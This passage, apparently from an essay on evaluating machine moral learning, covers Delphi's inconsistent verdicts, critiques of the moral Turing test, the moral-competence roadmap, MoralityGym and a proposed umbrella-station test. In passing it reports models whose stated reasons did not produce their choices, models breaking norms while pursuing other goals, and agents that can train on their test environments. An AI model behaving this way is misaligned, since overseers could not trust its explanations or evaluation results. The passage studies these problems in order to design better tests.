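The most obvious way to test moral learning is to compare a system's verdicts with people's. In 2021, Liwei Jiang, Jena Hwang and colleagues did this with Delphi, a language model they had trained on about 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations. The judgements were verdicts on written descriptions, so Delphi learned from testimony. People accepted about 92 percent of its answers about situations it had not seen, compared with about 52 percent for GPT-3, a much larger model without this training.

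Small changes in wording could still produce absurd results. The psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked Delphi whether he should kill one person to save another, and the answer was no. The answer was yes for saving 100 others, but no for saving 101. Other users got answers approving of genocide when they added that it would make everybody happy. The journal version of the study, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), also discusses the system's inconsistencies and social biases.

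These failures are compatible with 92 percent agreement because the test situations came from the same collections as the training examples, and people had described most of them in ordinary ways. Someone who wants a particular verdict can also keep rewording the question. If each wording had an independent 8 percent chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57 percent. Real errors are not independent, but a motivated user can try more than ten times.

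High agreement also doesn't show what the verdicts depend on. Someone counting lives might reasonably disagree with Austerweil about where to draw the line, but wouldn't approve when 100 people are saved and disapprove when 101 are. Delphi's answers evidently depended on something other than the number of people saved, even when they matched human opinion.

### From a moral Turing test to moral competence

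In a conversation, a tester could ask follow-up questions. In 2000, Colin Allen and two colleagues discussed a moral Turing test, in which a machine passes if an interrogator can't tell its answers about morality from a human's. A machine might be recognizable because it behaves better than people do, so they also described a version in which the judge compares the two agents' actions and says which agent is less moral.

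In *Against the moral Turing test* (2016), Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz rejected moral tests based on imitation, arguing that they reward deception and can pass a system whose reasoning is poor. They also argued that such tests set the standard too low, because a machine may be capable of better conduct than the humans it has to resemble. They proposed verification instead, in which designers build a reasoning process that people can inspect and that reliably predicts what the system will do.

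Their criticism has become more persuasive since language models learned to discuss ethics fluently. The remedy is harder to apply to these models, because their policies are encoded in neural networks that nobody can read as a set of reasons. A model can write out its reasoning, but that reasoning may not be what produced the action. In the study of Kohlberg's stages, for example, some models gave higher-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage.

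Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different way forward in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026). They distinguish moral performance, which means producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. This is narrower than the sense of moral competence used so far, which required only reliably good conduct. They name three obstacles to measuring it:

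- A model may reproduce the form of moral reasoning without the substance, which they call the facsimile problem.
- Many moral and non-moral considerations can bear on a single case, and their importance changes with the context.
- A model may serve people all over the world who reasonably disagree.

They recommend testing models on unusual cases that are unlikely to have appeared in training. In one, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The case superficially resembles incest, and a system that relies on the resemblance will condemn it. A competent system would recognise that it isn't incest, and might consider what it would mean for the child to have a biological father who is also a grandfather. They want such adversarial tests used alongside tests for positive evidence that a model's answers are based on the right considerations.

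This is a better target than agreement or resemblance, although it is still a proposal. It needs an account of which considerations are relevant. Most people could probably agree on these in the sperm donation case, but they would not for eating meat. Olson's test had the same difficulty because it needed a list of moral and conventional rules.

Verdicts are also only part of competence, as shown by the models that knew a norm but broke it while pursuing another goal. *MoralityGym* (2026) therefore tests how agents act. It places reinforcement learning agents in simulated moral dilemmas and scores their policies against a ranked set of norms called a morality chain. A chain might rank sparing a bystander above avoiding damage to oneself, and both above finishing the job. This makes the moral standard explicit and keeps it separate from success at the task. But the designers write the chain,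 and an agent can train in the environments where it will be tested. A high score would show that the agent had learned to follow the designers' ranking in those dilemmas, but not that it could recognise a consideration missing from the chain.

### A test that separates judgement from imitation

A better test could build on the example of the umbrellas at the station. Volunteers would play a simulated station game in which handing in an umbrella costs them real money. In the recorded games, lost umbrellas would always turn up in front of a camera and staff, and discarded ones where there was neither. A system would learn from the recordings, then act in the six kinds of situation they left out. The cooking game experiment also moved its agents to new settings, but the researchers matched the old features to the new ones by hand, which the system in this test would have to do itself.

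The average score across the six new situations would be misleading. A system that looks only for cameras gets two right, and one that copies whatever people did in the most similar recorded situation gets four right, even though it has not learned why people hand umbrellas in. The copying system gets the other two wrong, because it will leave a lost umbrella when no camera or staff are nearby and hand in a discarded one when both are present. The designers should report the results for these two situations separately and write down in advance what each kind of learner would do.

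They should then repeat both situations with changes that make no moral difference, such as a glove in place of the umbrella, a different station or a different description of the task. A single wording is not enough, because Delphi's answers could change with the phrasing. The system should also have another goal, such as catching a train, and in some trials it should gain something by leaving a lost umbrella behind. In Bandura's second experiment, the children showed what they had learned only when someone gave them a reason to use it.

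Designers can also test the reasons the system gives. If it says it handed in an umbrella because the owner would want it back, they can run the same scene with a note from the owner giving the umbrella to anybody who needs it. If the system still hands it in and gives the same explanation, that reason probably didn't guide its choice.

To find out whether the recordings taught the system anything, the designers need to compare four copies of the same model. One learns from the recordings, one from written explanations of why people return lost things, one from both and one from neither. If the copy with both does better than the copy with explanations alone, observation helps. If the copy with explanations alone does as well as any other, observation isn't needed for this task. If the copy with recordings alone passes and the copy with neither fails, the recordings were enough to change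 the result, at least for a model already trained on a great deal of human writing.

The hardest part of the test would use a fault that the volunteers share. Suppose the recordings come from people who return umbrellas to local residents but nearly always keep tourists' umbrellas. An accurate imitator will keep them too. If a system returns them, the designers should check the copy that learned from neither recordings nor explanations. If that copy also returns them, the system had this standard before it saw anyone at the station.
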